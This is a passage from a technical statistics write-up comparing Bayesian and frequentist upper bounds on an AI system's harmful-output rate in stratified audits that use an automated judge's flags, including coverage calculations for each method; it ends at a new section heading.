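After 1,500 reviews with no harm, a Beta($a$, $a$) prior on $p_U$ gives a posterior whose 95th percentile is roughly a constant divided by 1,500. The constant is 3.00 for the uniform prior ($a=1$), 1.92 for Jeffreys ($a=1/2$) and 1.47 for $a=1/3$, and it approaches zero as $a$ does. More harm-free reviews lower all of these bounds in the same proportion, so the relative differences between them remain. The prior keeps its influence here, unlike in most large samples, because the sample contains no harms from which to learn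 the rate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the example of a trial in which none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new X-ray contrast agent. Priors of the form Beta($a$, $a$) that statisticians call noninformative give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis whose result depends so much on the choice of prior cannot claim to be objective.

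Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, defend the uniform prior, which they call the Bayes-Laplace prior. They find that, of the common noninformative priors, only this one and a prior due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. Their earlier paper, *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), compares priors for samples with no events. They object that priors with a parameter below 1, especially one close to zero, put too much information into the posterior. A density that goes to infinity at zero already favours tiny harm rates, and a sample with no harm contains no events to offset this.

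Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, answers that the uniform prior can also be too informative, in the opposite direction. When a large sample contains one event, the uniform prior puts about 74% of the posterior probability above the observed rate. Kerman proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which divides the probability almost equally above and below the observed rate. This balance requires at least one event, because with no events the observed rate is zero and all the probability lies above it, whatever the prior.

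Kerman's prior might suit someone who wants a best guess after finding one or two harms. After a clean audit, it gives an upper bound of 0.098%. If the judge misses every harm and the true rate is just above this, the bound is too low in 23% of audits. The uniform prior is easier to justify for upper bounds, mainly because it nearly reproduces the frequentist bound.

Independent priors also imply that the judge is probably poor at catching harm, which few auditors would accept. If $p_F$ and $p_U$ have independent uniform priors, each is equally likely to be the larger, so when the judge flags 1% of outputs, its median sensitivity is 1%, the same as flagging at random. The probability that the judge catches more than half of all harm is about 0.5% under uniform priors and about 4% under Jeffreys priors. *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023), which concerns trials with a treatment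 group and a control group, describes the Bayesian task as specifying a joint prior for both binomial parameters. In an audit, there is reason to link the two parameters in that prior because the judge is meant to flag the outputs that are more likely to be harmful.

### Informative priors in practice

Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge. In the contrast-agent trial, the older agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. For the new agent, they chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits these judgements, and after 167 patients without a reaction the upper bound falls to 0.11%. They then varied the strength of the prior between the equivalent of 1 and 5,000 patients while keeping the mean fixed, and the bound never rose above 0.4%.

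The example also shows how an informative prior can affect a bound more than its author intended. The bound of 0.11% is below the older agent's known risk. Yet if the new agent had the same risk as the old one, 78% of samples of 167 patients would contain no reaction, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the new agent is safer. The bound is low mainly because of the prior. Two reasonable assumptions, about its mean and upper tail, put its first parameter so close to zero that the prior gives a probability of about 88% to a risk below 0.11% before any patient receives the agent.

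#### A prior on judge sensitivity

In an audit, the most natural prior knowledge is about the judge. An auditor can put priors on the overall harm rate $\theta$ and the judge's sensitivity $s$. The harm rates among flagged and unflagged outputs are then $p_F=s\theta/w_F$ and $p_U=(1-s)\theta/w_U$.

A clean audit of the running example has probability $e^{-\theta R(s)}$, where $R(s)=50{,}000\,s+1{,}515\,(1-s)$ is the number of simple random reviews that would give the same evidence. With a flat prior on $\theta$ and a prior density $\pi(s)$ on sensitivity, the posterior probability that the harm rate exceeds $t$ is

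$$\Pr(\theta>t\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\int_0^1 \pi(s)\,e^{-tR(s)}/R(s)\,ds}{\int_0^1 \pi(s)/R(s)\,ds}.$$

The bound is the $t$ that makes this 5%. A program can find it by drawing values of $s$ from the prior, weighting each by $1/R(s)$, and, for each one, drawing $\theta$ from an exponential distribution with mean $1/R(s)$. The weights shift belief towards poor judges because a clean audit is more likely when the judge is poor.

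Suppose the auditor believes that the judge catches about 80% of harm and chooses a Beta(8, 2) prior for its sensitivity. The bound after a clean audit is 0.008%, or 80 harmful outputs per million. If the true sensitivity is 80% and the true harm rate is just above the bound, only 4% of audits are clean, so coverage is satisfactory. At the same harm rate, the bound is too low in 13% of audits if the true sensitivity is 50%, 41% if it is 20%, and 89% if the judge misses everything.

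The table gives the bound for several priors. The last column is the share of audits with too low a bound if the judge misses every harm and the true rate is just above the bound.

| Prior on judge sensitivity | Bound after a clean audit | Too low if the judge misses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2), mean 80% | 0.008% | 89% |
| The same, with a 1% chance that the judge misses everything | 0.094% | 24% |
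| The same, with a 10% chance that the judge misses everything | 0.178% | 7% |
| Uniform, mean 50% | 0.075% | 32% |
| Beta(2, 8), mean 20% | 0.061% | 40% |

Allowing a 1% chance that the judge misses every harm raises the bound about twelvefold. With a 10% chance, the bound is only a tenth below the exact bound. Finding no harms in the audit raises that probability from 10% to 74%, because under a flat prior on $\theta$ the auditor expected to find harms if the judge worked.

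A prior's mean sensitivity is a poor guide to the bound it gives. The uniform prior has a higher mean than Beta(2, 8) but still gives a higher bound, because it puts more probability on sensitivities very close to zero. An auditor who proposes a prior on sensitivity should therefore justify how much probability it puts near zero. Planted harms are weak evidence for that choice, as they are for a high minimum sensitivity.

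The flat prior on $\theta$ also matters. An auditor who was already nearly certain that the harm rate was below 10 per million would expect a clean audit whether the judge was good or bad. A clean audit would then hardly change the auditor's opinion of the judge, and the bound would be low mainly because of the prior.

The uniform prior gives a bound of 0.075%, nearly three times the 0.027% from Jaworski and Zieliński's averaging method. Unlike plain averaging, the Bayesian calculation gives more weight to the judges that make a clean audit likely, so its bound is higher.

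#### A prior that makes flagged outputs riskier

A simpler way to use the flags is to start with uniform priors and exclude every pair of rates in which $p_F < r\,p_U$. In the simulation, the auditor draws pairs from the uniform-prior posteriors and keeps only those with $p_F \ge r\,p_U$.

For a clean audit, the Bayesian bounds are 0.152% with $r=1$, 0.052% with $r=10$ and 0.014% with $r=100$. The exact bounds under the same assumptions are 0.150%, 0.050% and 0.012%. The Bayesian bounds are slightly higher because they allow for some additional harm among flagged outputs. The prior adds no accuracy beyond what the assumption supplies, and if the assumption is false, the Bayesian bound fails in the same way as the exact bound. The Bayesian method is appealing because the same code works for any counts and any other constraint the auditor wants to add.

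#### A hierarchical prior linking the strata

A hierarchical prior models the harm rates of several groups as draws from a common distribution, which is estimated from the data. In *Appendix A*, Leonard (2021) revisits an example from his 1973 doctoral thesis, in which he estimates the proportion of women in each of ten similar courses. He places a normal prior on the log-odds of each proportion, which moves the estimates from the observed proportions towards a common value of 0.280. In such a model, the estimates for courses with few students generally move furthest because they are based on less data.

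This works because the ten courses are similar and numerous enough to show how much they vary. An audit has two strata, which give only one difference from which to estimate variation, so the prior on the amount of variation determines how strongly the model links the two strata. If that prior forces the two rates to be equal, the bound for uniform priors becomes the pooled one. In Outcome A it falls from 0.199% to 0.150%, and in Outcome B it rises from 0.205% to 0.387% because the three flagged harms now count as evidence about unflagged outputs.

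The ordinary hierarchical model also assumes that, before seeing the counts, the auditor has no reason to expect one group to be riskier than another. That is wrong for flagged and unflagged outputs. An auditor could correct this by centring the difference in log-odds on a positive value, but an audit that found no harm would provide little evidence about whether that value was right.

Linking makes more sense across repeated audits of the same system. If the experts have audited twelve months of traffic with the same judge, the twelve unflagged rates resemble Leonard's courses, and harms found in earlier months can inform the bound for the latest one. A new kind of misuse or an update to the system could still make the latest month different.

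### Does a Bayesian bound need coverage?

Agresti and Min (2001) point out in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that the traditional definition of a confidence interval requires it to be exact. Most of the criticism of Bayesian bounds above applies this standard. A Bayesian can reply that a credible bound is meant to give the probability that this system's harm rate lies below a certain number, given the prior and this audit, and not to meet that standard. If the auditor has good reason to think that this system's judge is not useless, the rule's failure rate for a hypothetical system with a useless judge is a separate matter.

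Coverage is also an incomplete test of a bound's quality. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* compares several procedures that rescuers might use to locate a hatch. Each procedure produces intervals that contain the true position 50% of the time, but the intervals contain particular false positions at different rates. Similarly, two upper bounds with 95% coverage can differ greatly in how informative they are about a safe system.

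The Bayesian approach can also give the probability that a company's harm rate is below a given value, which a confidence bound cannot. After Outcome A, the probability that the rate is below 0.1% is 77% under uniform priors and 92% under Jeffreys priors. The company has to defend its choice of prior, since choosing between these two changes the answer by 15 percentage points.

Winkler and colleagues argue that deliberately cautious bounds can mislead. When the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the screening programme had recorded about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while using the mean of their posterior distribution gave 5.3%. The cautious bound was too reassuring because assuming a higher false-positive rate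 makes a positive result less alarming. They advise people to be candid about what they know and to report the whole posterior distribution.

An auditor should follow this advice when the harm rate feeds into another calculation. For instance, a company that uses an upper bound on the harm rate to estimate how many harms a new filter would prevent will probably overestimate the filter's benefit. The posterior distribution is more useful for such a decision than any single bound.

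For a public claim that the harm rate is below a limit, by contrast, a higher bound is more cautious, and the developer who publishes the claim usually chooses the prior. Readers who do not share that prior have no reason to accept the 95% probability based on it. With the Beta(8, 2) prior on sensitivity, the bound would also fall below the true harm rate most often for systems whose judges miss the most harm, which are the systems that most need an audit. Meeting the frequentist standard protects readers against both problems, but the resulting bound will often be much too high.

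A developer with good evidence about its judge can publish a Bayesian bound beside one that assumes nothing about the judge. In Outcome A with the Beta(8, 2) prior, the two bounds would be 0.008% and 0.198%. Readers could see that the 25-fold difference comes from belief about the judge, and they could ask for the evidence behind that belief.

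## Approximate bounds built on an estimated variance

Survey statisticians usually compute an upper bound with a formula that adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the estimated harm rate. These formulas require no worst-case search or simulation, and standard software applies them automatically. But several of them give bounds that are far too low when experts confirm harms only among flagged outputs. In Outcome B, those bounds are between 0.012% and 0.015%, less than a tenth of the exact bound of 0.199%. Other formulas that look similar give about 0.18%, which is only slightly too low.

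### The Wald bound

The simplest formula is the Wald bound:

$$B=\hat\theta+z\sqrt{v},\qquad v=w_F^2\,\frac{\hat p_F(1-\hat p_F)}{n_F-1}+w_U^2\,\frac{\hat p_U(1-\hat p_U)}{n_U-1}.$$

Here $\hat p_F=x_F/n_F$ and $\hat p_U=x_U/n_U$ are the observed harm rates, $v$ is the estimated variance of $\hat\theta$, and $z=1.645$ is the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* documents a survey program that uses Wald-type limits by default but offers alternatives for very small and very large proportions.

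In Outcome B, the estimate is 60 harmful outputs per million and the standard error is 35 per million. The bound is 60 + 1.645 × 35 = 117 per million, or 0.012%.

All of that standard error comes from the flagged stratum. Since $\hat p_U$ is zero, the second term of $v$ is zero, so the formula treats the unflagged harm rate as known to be exactly zero, however many unflagged outputs were reviewed. If experts had read 15 unflagged outputs instead of 1,500 and found no harm, the Wald bound would still be 117 per million, while the exact bound would be about 18%.

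Suppose the system has 60 flagged and 1,000 unflagged harmful outputs per million. Experts would find three flagged harms on average, and in 22% of audits they would find no unflagged ones. An audit that found three flagged harms and no unflagged ones would produce a bound near 117 per million, although the true rate is 1,060.

With one unflagged harm, as in Outcome C, the second term of $v$ is no longer zero and the bound is 0.181%, about 15 times as high as in Outcome B. In Outcome A, where the audit finds no harms, both terms are zero and so is the bound. A bound of zero is not credible, so the fault is easy to notice there. It is much harder to notice in Outcome B, where the bound is positive and plausible.

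### Correcting for skewness

When harms are rare, the estimate is usually a little too low and occasionally much too high. Its standard error also tends to be too small in the same audits in which the estimate is too low. Both effects make the Wald bound fail too often. The Kott-Liu bound, one of the skewness-corrected methods that Liu and Kott compared, moves the limit upwards to compensate:

$$B=\hat\theta+\delta+\sqrt{z^2v+\delta^2},\qquad \delta=\Big(\frac{z^2}{3}+\frac16\Big)\frac{m_3}{v},$$

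where $m_3$ estimates the third central moment of $\hat\theta$, a measure of how lopsided its distribution is:

$$m_3=\sum_{h=F,U} w_h^3\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)(1-2\hat p_h)}{(n_h-1)(n_h-2)}.$$

For rare harms, $\delta$ is roughly the weight of one confirmed harm. But in Outcome B only the flagged stratum contributes to $m_3$ and $v$, so the formula uses the weight of a flagged harm. The correction is 21 per million, whereas an unflagged harm has a weight of 660. The bound rises from 117 to 142 per million (0.014%).

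Liu and Kott also tested a version that replaces $z$ with a slightly larger value from Student's t-distribution to allow for error in the estimated variance. This version barely changes the bound in Outcome B because it estimates that error from the same counts.

After a clean audit, $m_3/v$ is zero divided by zero. For this case Kott and Liu recommend a second version of their formula, which assumes that both strata have the same harm rate. An auditor who follows the recommendation would publish 0.139% after finding no harms (Outcome A) and 0.014% after finding three (Outcome B). Using the equal-rates version in Outcome B would give 0.153%, because it calculates the variance from the overall estimate and so leaves some variance in the unflagged stratum.

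*Better Coverage Intervals for Estimators from a Complex Sample Survey* (Kott, 2020) reports a rule of thumb, conjectured by Kott and Liu, that the correction is good enough when the skewness of the estimate, $m_3/v^{3/2}$, is below 1 in absolute value. The corresponding limit for Wald bounds, adapted from a textbook by Cochran, is 0.2. The estimated skewness is 0.57 in Outcome B and just under 1 in Outcome C. Outcome B therefore looks safer by this test, but its bound is a fourteenth of the exact bound, while the bound in Outcome C, 0.272%, is within 15% of the exact bound. An auditor can't use the test to detect that the variance estimate omits the unflagged stratum, because the estimated skewness omits it too.

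### Effective sample sizes

Another approach converts the stratified audit into an equivalent simple random sample and then applies a single-sample method. The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would give the same estimated variance:

$$n^*=\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{v},\qquad x^*=n^*\hat\theta .$$

In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998), Korn and Graubard proposed a modified Clopper-Pearson interval for surveys with few positive cases. Its upper limit is the 95th percentile of a Beta($x^*+1$, $n^*-x^*$) distribution. The counts $x^*$ and $n^*$ need not be whole numbers. If the estimated variance is zero, $n^*$ is the number of reviews.

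In Outcome A, the bound is therefore the pooled Clopper-Pearson bound for 2,000 reviews, 0.150%. In Outcome B, the effective sample size is about 50,200, with about three harms, and the bound is 155 per million, or 0.015%, so finding three harms lowers the bound almost tenfold.

If the judge flags every harmful output, the flagged sample is equivalent to 50,000 simple random reviews, close to the effective sample size of 50,200. The exact bound in Outcome B would then be 154 per million, nearly the same as Korn and Graubard's. An auditor who uses the Korn and Graubard bound has therefore in effect assumed, without deciding to, that the judge misses no harmful outputs. In Outcome C, the effective sample size falls to about 1,650, fewer than the 2,000 outputs that experts read, and the bound rises to 0.306%.

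*Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* raises a related worry about a 1999 New Zealand survey of gambling. The statisticians who analysed the survey wanted to use Korn and Graubard's method for the shares of problem and pathological gamblers, estimated at 1.3% and 0.5%, but the survey's weights varied widely, unlike those in Korn and Graubard's simulations. The weights in the running example also vary widely, with the largest 33 times the smallest.

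The Wilson bound has the same problem when it uses an effective sample size. For a simple random sample, the method tests each candidate rate $p$ using the variance that rate implies, $p(1-p)/n$, which stays positive even when experts find no harm. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts the method to complex surveys by replacing $n$ with an effective sample size $n^*$, calculated from the observed counts. This calculation requires both $\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)$ and $v$ to be positive, so $n^*$ cannot be calculated in Outcome A. In Outcome B, both are positive and the bound is 150 per million, or 0.015%.

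### Why resampling does not help

The ordinary bootstrap appears to avoid these formulas. The auditor draws 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged outputs at random from those the experts have reviewed, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate. The auditor does this thousands of times and uses the 95th percentile of the estimates as the bound.

In Outcome B, all 1,500 reviewed unflagged outputs are harmless, so they are harmless in every resample too, and only the number of harms among flagged outputs varies. The 95th percentile of that number is six, which gives a bound of 6 × 20 = 120 per million, almost the same as the Wald bound. If the audit finds no harms at all, no resample contains any and the bound is zero, however many resamples are drawn. Simulating new counts from the estimated rates gives the same result, since an estimated rate of zero never generates a harm.

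*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald formula, perform poorly in small evaluations of language models, and so do bootstrap intervals. It recommends Bayesian intervals and more suitable frequentist ones. An audit with 2,000 reviews is larger than the few hundred that the paper counts as small, but when the unflagged sample contains no harms, the total number of reviews is a poor guide to whether the approximation works.

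### Adding imaginary counts

A simple way to keep some variance in a stratum with no confirmed harm is to add imaginary outputs to it. Price and Bonett (2004), in *An Improved Confidence Interval for a Linear Function of Binomial Proportions*, extend this adjustment from single proportions and differences to any weighted sum. With $k$ strata, the auditor adds $h=2/k$ harmful and $h$ harmless outputs to each sample and uses the adjusted rates

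$$\tilde p_i=\frac{x_i+h}{n_i+2h}$$

in the Wald formula, with $n_i+2h$ in place of $n_i-1$. An audit with two strata gets one imaginary harm in each. In Outcome B, the adjusted estimate is 739 per million and its standard error is 660 per million, so the bound is 739 + 1.645 × 660 = 1,825 per million, or 0.182%.

The bound depends on details that have little to do with the audit. The 2 in $2/k$ is $z^2/2$, rounded, for a two-sided 95% interval, where $z$ is 1.96. An auditor who recalculates $z^2/2$ for a one-sided bound gets 1.35, adds only 0.68 of a harm to each stratum, and lowers the bound in Outcome B to 0.141%.

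The number of strata matters even more. Suppose the auditor splits the flagged stratum into nine equal bands by the judge's score and spreads the 500 flagged reviews evenly among them. With ten strata, the unflagged one gets a fifth of an imaginary harm instead of a whole one. The bound after a clean audit then falls from 0.176% to about 0.066%, although experts have read no more unflagged outputs than before. Price and Bonett (2014), in *A comparison of two varying coefficient meta-analysis methods*, used the adjustment on as many as 100 proportions at once, where each group receives a fiftieth of a count. They found that it worked well, but their simulations used true rates of at least 2%.

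Escudeiro, Freitas and Afreixo, in *Approximate confidence intervals for a linear combination of binomial proportions*, make the added counts depend on the weights. Their number for stratum $i$, when calculating an upper limit, is

$$h_i=\frac{z^2}{2}\left(\mathbf 1[x_i=0]+\frac{w_i^2/n_i}{\sum_j w_j^2/n_j}\right).$$

The first term adds more when experts have found no harm in the stratum, and the second is the stratum's share of the variance when all strata have the same harm rate. In Outcome B, nearly all of the addition goes to the unflagged stratum, which receives 2.7 imaginary harms, and the bound is 0.362%. This method avoids the zero-variance fault, and splitting the flagged stratum would hardly change the bound, but the bound is almost twice the exact one.

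### Score and Wilson bounds with a variance for each stratum

The score bound extends Wilson's idea to two strata without an effective sample size. For each candidate overall rate $\theta$, the auditor finds the pair of stratum rates $\bar p_F$ and $\bar p_U$ that makes the observed counts most likely among all pairs with that overall rate. The bound is the value of $\theta$ above the estimate that solves

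$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^2=z^2\left[w_F^2\,\frac{\bar p_F(1-\bar p_F)}{n_F}+w_U^2\,\frac{\bar p_U(1-\bar p_U)}{n_U}\right].$$

In Outcome B, any candidate rate above 60 per million requires some extra harm among flagged or unflagged outputs. Experts reviewed flagged outputs far more thoroughly, so the most likely explanation puts nearly all of it among unflagged ones. At the solution, 62 of every million outputs are flagged and harmful and 1,780 are unflagged and harmful, which gives a bound of 0.184%. The unflagged stratum still contributes variance because the equation uses the harm rate that the candidate implies for it.

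Zou and colleagues reach nearly the same answer with less computation. Zou, Huang and Zhang (2009), in *A note on confidence interval estimation for a linear function*, use the method of variance estimates recovery, or MOVER, which combines separate limits for each stratum. If $u_F$ and $u_U$ are the upper limits, the combined bound is

$$B=\hat\theta+\sqrt{w_F^2(u_F-\hat p_F)^2+w_U^2(u_U-\hat p_U)^2}.$$

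They use the Wilson upper limit in each stratum:

$$u=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

For a Wilson limit $u$, the method recovers the variance $(u-\hat p)^2/z^2 = u(1-u)/n$, which is the variance the observed rate would have if the true rate were $u$. With no harm in the sample, $u$ is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about $2.71/n$. In Outcome B, the distances from the observed rates to their limits, multiplied by the stratum weights, are 89 per million for the flagged stratum and 1,782 per million for the unflagged one. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1,785, and adding the estimate of 60 gives an upper bound of 1,845 per million, or 0.184%.

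Taking the square root of the summed squares avoids the unnecessary conservatism of Wright's sum of separate bounds, which adds the two distances directly. It is still an approximation, and when an audit finds no harms, the Wilson limit is too low, at $2.71/n$ instead of $3.00/n$. If the judge misses every harm and the true rate is just above 0.178%, 6.7% of audits find no harms, and the score and MOVER bounds fall below the true rate in all of them.

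An auditor can remove most of that shortfall by replacing the Wilson limits for each stratum with Clopper-Pearson limits. Tang (2021), in *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter*, advises starting from a single-sample interval with good properties, because the combined interval inherits them. With this change, MOVER gives 0.198%, 0.204% and 0.319% in the three outcomes, all within 3% of the exact bounds and none below them. These results don't prove that the method is exact for every audit, but an auditor can calculate its coverage directly for the planned sample sizes.

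The stratified Wilson bound, from Yan and Su, in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, adds the weighted limits directly but computes each at a lower confidence level. As Tang explains, it replaces $z$ with

$$z'=z\;\frac{\sqrt{w_F^2\hat\sigma_F^2+w_U^2\hat\sigma_U^2}}{w_F\hat\sigma_F+w_U\hat\sigma_U},$$

where $\hat\sigma_F$ and $\hat\sigma_U$ are the estimated standard errors of the two observed rates. These are plug-in estimates, but here the consequence is mild. In Outcome B, $\hat\sigma_U$ is zero, the fraction equals 1, and $z'$ is the same as $z$. The auditor then adds two ordinary 95% Wilson limits, which gives 0.193%. In Outcome A the fraction is zero divided by zero. Leaving $z$ unchanged in that case gives 0.184%.

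Software for these methods may use the wrong weights unless the auditor supplies 0.01 and 0.99, the strata's actual shares of outputs. Only these shares give the system's harm rate. The routine in *update_weights_strat_wilson* instead estimates weights that make the stratified Wilson interval short. The R package described in *Single rate* assumes by default that all strata share one true rate, and its default weights in effect weight strata by their numbers of reviews. In Outcome B, those defaults would change the estimate from 0.006% to the pooled 0.15%.

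The table compares the methods, using the special rules above where a formula breaks down in Outcome A.

| Method | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 | 0.012% | 0.181% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0 | 0.012% | 0.204% |
| Kott-Liu | 0.139% | 0.014% | 0.272% |
| Wilson, effective sample size | undefined | 0.015% | 0.290% |
| Korn-Graubard | 0.150% | 0.015% | 0.306% |
| Added counts ($h=1$) | 0.176% | 0.182% | 0.293% |
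| Score | 0.178% | 0.184% | 0.301% |
| MOVER, Wilson limits | 0.178% | 0.184% | 0.301% |
| Stratified Wilson | 0.184% | 0.193% | 0.292% |
| MOVER, Clopper-Pearson limits | 0.198% | 0.204% | 0.319% |
| Exact, ordered by estimated rate | 0.198% | 0.199% | 0.314% |

The fault is hard to see in outcome C, where the Korn-Graubard bound is closer to the exact bound than the score bound is. An auditor who compared methods only on audits with an unflagged harm might well prefer the Korn-Graubard bound.

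### Liu and Kott's floor

Liu and Kott noticed that coverage could fall sharply near zero when sampling fractions differ between strata, even for the Clopper-Pearson bound with an effective sample size. They suggest a floor below which no upper bound may go. If $N$ is the total number of outputs and $f$ is the smallest sampling fraction in any stratum, the floor is

$$B_{\min}=1-0.05^{1/(Nf)} .$$

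This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for a simple random sample of $Nf$ outputs in which none were harmful. It treats every stratum as if experts had reviewed it at the lowest rate used in any stratum.

In the running example, the smallest fraction is one in 660, so $Nf$ is 1,515 and the floor is 1,975 per million, or 0.198%. This matches the lowest valid bound after a clean audit because $Nf$ equals $n_U/w_U$, whose reciprocal is the larger weight per review, $c_M$. For small rates, both the floor and the zero-harm bound are therefore $3.00\times c_M$.

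The floor is also never below the exact zero-harm bound, even without the approximation. Take any pair of harm rates that gives a clean audit a probability of at least 5%. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\ln(1-\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_h w_h\ln(1-p_h)\;\ge\;c_M\sum_h n_h\ln(1-p_h)\;\ge\;c_M\ln 0.05 .$$

The middle step replaces each $w_h/n_h$ with the largest one, which can only lower a sum of negative terms. The overall rate $\theta$ is therefore at most the floor, $1-0.05^{c_M}$.

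Liu and Kott present the floor as a cautious policy and warn that it will often be very conservative. The case for the floor is stronger than they suggest when an auditor assumes nothing about the judge, because an exact bound can be below 0.198% in Outcome B only if it decreases when experts find more harm. The floor raises the five faulty bounds in Outcome B from about 0.01% to 0.198%, just under the exact bound of 0.199%.

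The floor does not completely fix these bounds, because it does not account for the harms that experts have confirmed. If experts found 30 flagged harms and no unflagged ones, the Wald bound would be about 775 per million and the floor would raise it to 1,975, but the exact bound is about 2,400. The Wald bound would not rise above the floor until experts had confirmed about 85 flagged harms. MOVER with Clopper-Pearson limits needs no floor in these cases, because it starts from the estimate and then adds the uncertainty about unflagged outputs.

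A justified assumption about the judge lowers the floor but makes this weakness worse. If flagged outputs are at least ten times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, the zero-harm bound is 0.050%. With that floor, all five faulty methods would give 0.050% in Outcome B, less than half the exact bound of 0.113% under the same assumption.

Liu and Kott also advise against using widely different sampling fractions across strata for a one-sided bound on a small proportion. An auditor who over-samples flagged outputs to find more harms deliberately departs from this advice, so a method that leaves out the variance from unflagged outputs is especially unsuitable for this design.

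## How often each bound covers the true rate

For one plausible system in the running example, the Korn-Graubard bound is at or above the true harm rate in only 32% of audits, instead of the intended 95%. If the judge catches all the harm or none of it, the same bound almost always covers the true rate. Coverage therefore has to be calculated for many pairs of flagged and unflagged harm rates, but most published simulations include few pairs that resemble an audit of rare harms.

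### A worked calculation

Suppose that a judge flags 1% of outputs, and that 0.6% of flagged outputs and 0.02% of unflagged outputs are harmful. In every million outputs, the judge flags 60 harmful ones and misses 198, so the true rate is 258 per million. The judge still has some value, since it catches 23% of harmful outputs and the outputs it flags are 30 times as likely to be harmful as the others.

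The first step is to list the outcomes that give a bound below 258 per million. If experts find no unflagged harm, the Korn-Graubard bound depends on the number of flagged harms:

| Flagged harms found | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, per million | 1,497 | 95 | 155 | 236 | 262 |

Finding a single unflagged harm raises the bound to about 3,000 per million, so the bound is too low exactly when experts find one to six flagged harms and no unflagged ones.

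The second step is to add up the probabilities of those outcomes. Experts find between one and six flagged harms in 91.8% of audits, and no unflagged harm in 74.1%. The samples are independent, so both happen in 0.918 × 0.741 = 68% of audits. The bound misses the true rate in those audits, so its coverage is 32%. The Wald bound's coverage is slightly worse, at 26%, mainly because it also fails when experts find no harms.

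Coverage doesn't measure how far a bound falls below the true rate when it fails. In the earlier Wald example, where the judge missed 1,000 harmful outputs per million instead of 198, the Korn-Graubard bound has higher coverage, at 79%, but it misses by much more when it fails. A sample with three flagged harms and no unflagged ones still gives a bound of 155 per million, when the true rate is 1,060.

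### The same harm rate with different judges

Many studies plot coverage as a single curve against the overall rate. With two strata, such a curve fixes how the harm is divided between them, and the result can depend almost entirely on that choice. This table keeps the true rate at 258 per million and changes only the judge's sensitivity:

| Share of harm that the judge flags | Coverage of the Korn-Graubard bound |
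|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% (equal rates in both strata) | 92% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 23% | 32% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 97% |

If the judge flags no harmful outputs, experts never find harm in the flagged sample. The bound is then 1,497 per million after a clean audit and higher after any other, so it always covers the true rate tested here. If the judge flags all harmful outputs, the flagged sample is as informative as the method assumes. The bound can fall below the true rate when the judge flags enough harm to make the estimated variance positive but still misses most of it. Testing only a perfect judge and a useless one would not reveal this problem.

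A coarse grid can also miss the problem, because coverage falls by half between sensitivities of 0% and 10%. A search should use steps well below one percentage point there.

The search is easier for bounds that never fall when experts find more harm. If the judge's sensitivity is fixed, the same outcomes give too low a bound at every overall rate between two neighboring values that the bound can take. Those outcomes have few harms, so they become less likely as the rate rises. Coverage therefore climbs until the rate passes the bound's next possible value, then drops. A program has to check only the rates just above these values, once for each sensitivity. This shortcut doesn't work for the Korn-Graubard and Kott-Liu bounds because both fall sharply when the first flagged harm appears.

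### Coverage just above the zero-harm bound

The easiest of these rates to check by hand is just above the bound a method gives after a clean audit. At that rate, every clean audit gives a bound that is too low. The table gives the coverage at that rate for two poor judges, one that misses every harm and one whose flags are uninformative, so that $p_F=p_U$.

| Method | Zero-harm bound | Judge misses every harm | Flags are uninformative |
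|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, ordered by estimated rate | 0.198% | 95% | 98% |
| Pooled Clopper-Pearson | 0.150% | 90% | 95% |
| Jeffreys prior for each stratum | 0.128% | 86% | 92% |
| Pooled Jeffreys | 0.096% | 77% | 85% |

In the third row, for example, 14% of audits are clean if the judge misses every harm. If the flags are uninformative, the 500 reviews of flagged outputs can also reveal harm, so only 8% of audits are clean.

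All four methods in the table have coverage of at least 99.7% at these rates when the judge is moderately good, with flagged outputs ten times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones (a sensitivity of only 9%).

Each figure in the table is an upper limit on that method's minimum coverage, because coverage may be lower at other rates.

With a judge that misses every harm, the pooled Clopper-Pearson bound has 90% coverage when the true rate is just above 0.150%, 84% just above 0.387% (the bound for three harms), and about 74% just above the bound for ten. Coverage keeps falling as the true rate rises because the 500 flagged reviews add to the sample size but contain no harms. This does not contradict the earlier proof, which requires flagged outputs to be at least as harmful as unflagged ones.

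The exact bound's coverage also dips again, but never below 95%. With uninformative flags, coverage is 98% when the true rate is just above the zero-harm bound, and falls to 95.0% when the true rate is just above 0.1985%, the bound for Outcome B. At that rate, the bound is too low for audits that find one, two or three flagged harms, as well as for audits that find no harms.

When the judge misses every harm, coverage for the stratum Jeffreys bound falls further at the first dip than at the second. The second dip, to about 90%, comes just above a true rate of 0.259%, which is the bound for a single unflagged harm.

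### Published simulations with unequal sampling

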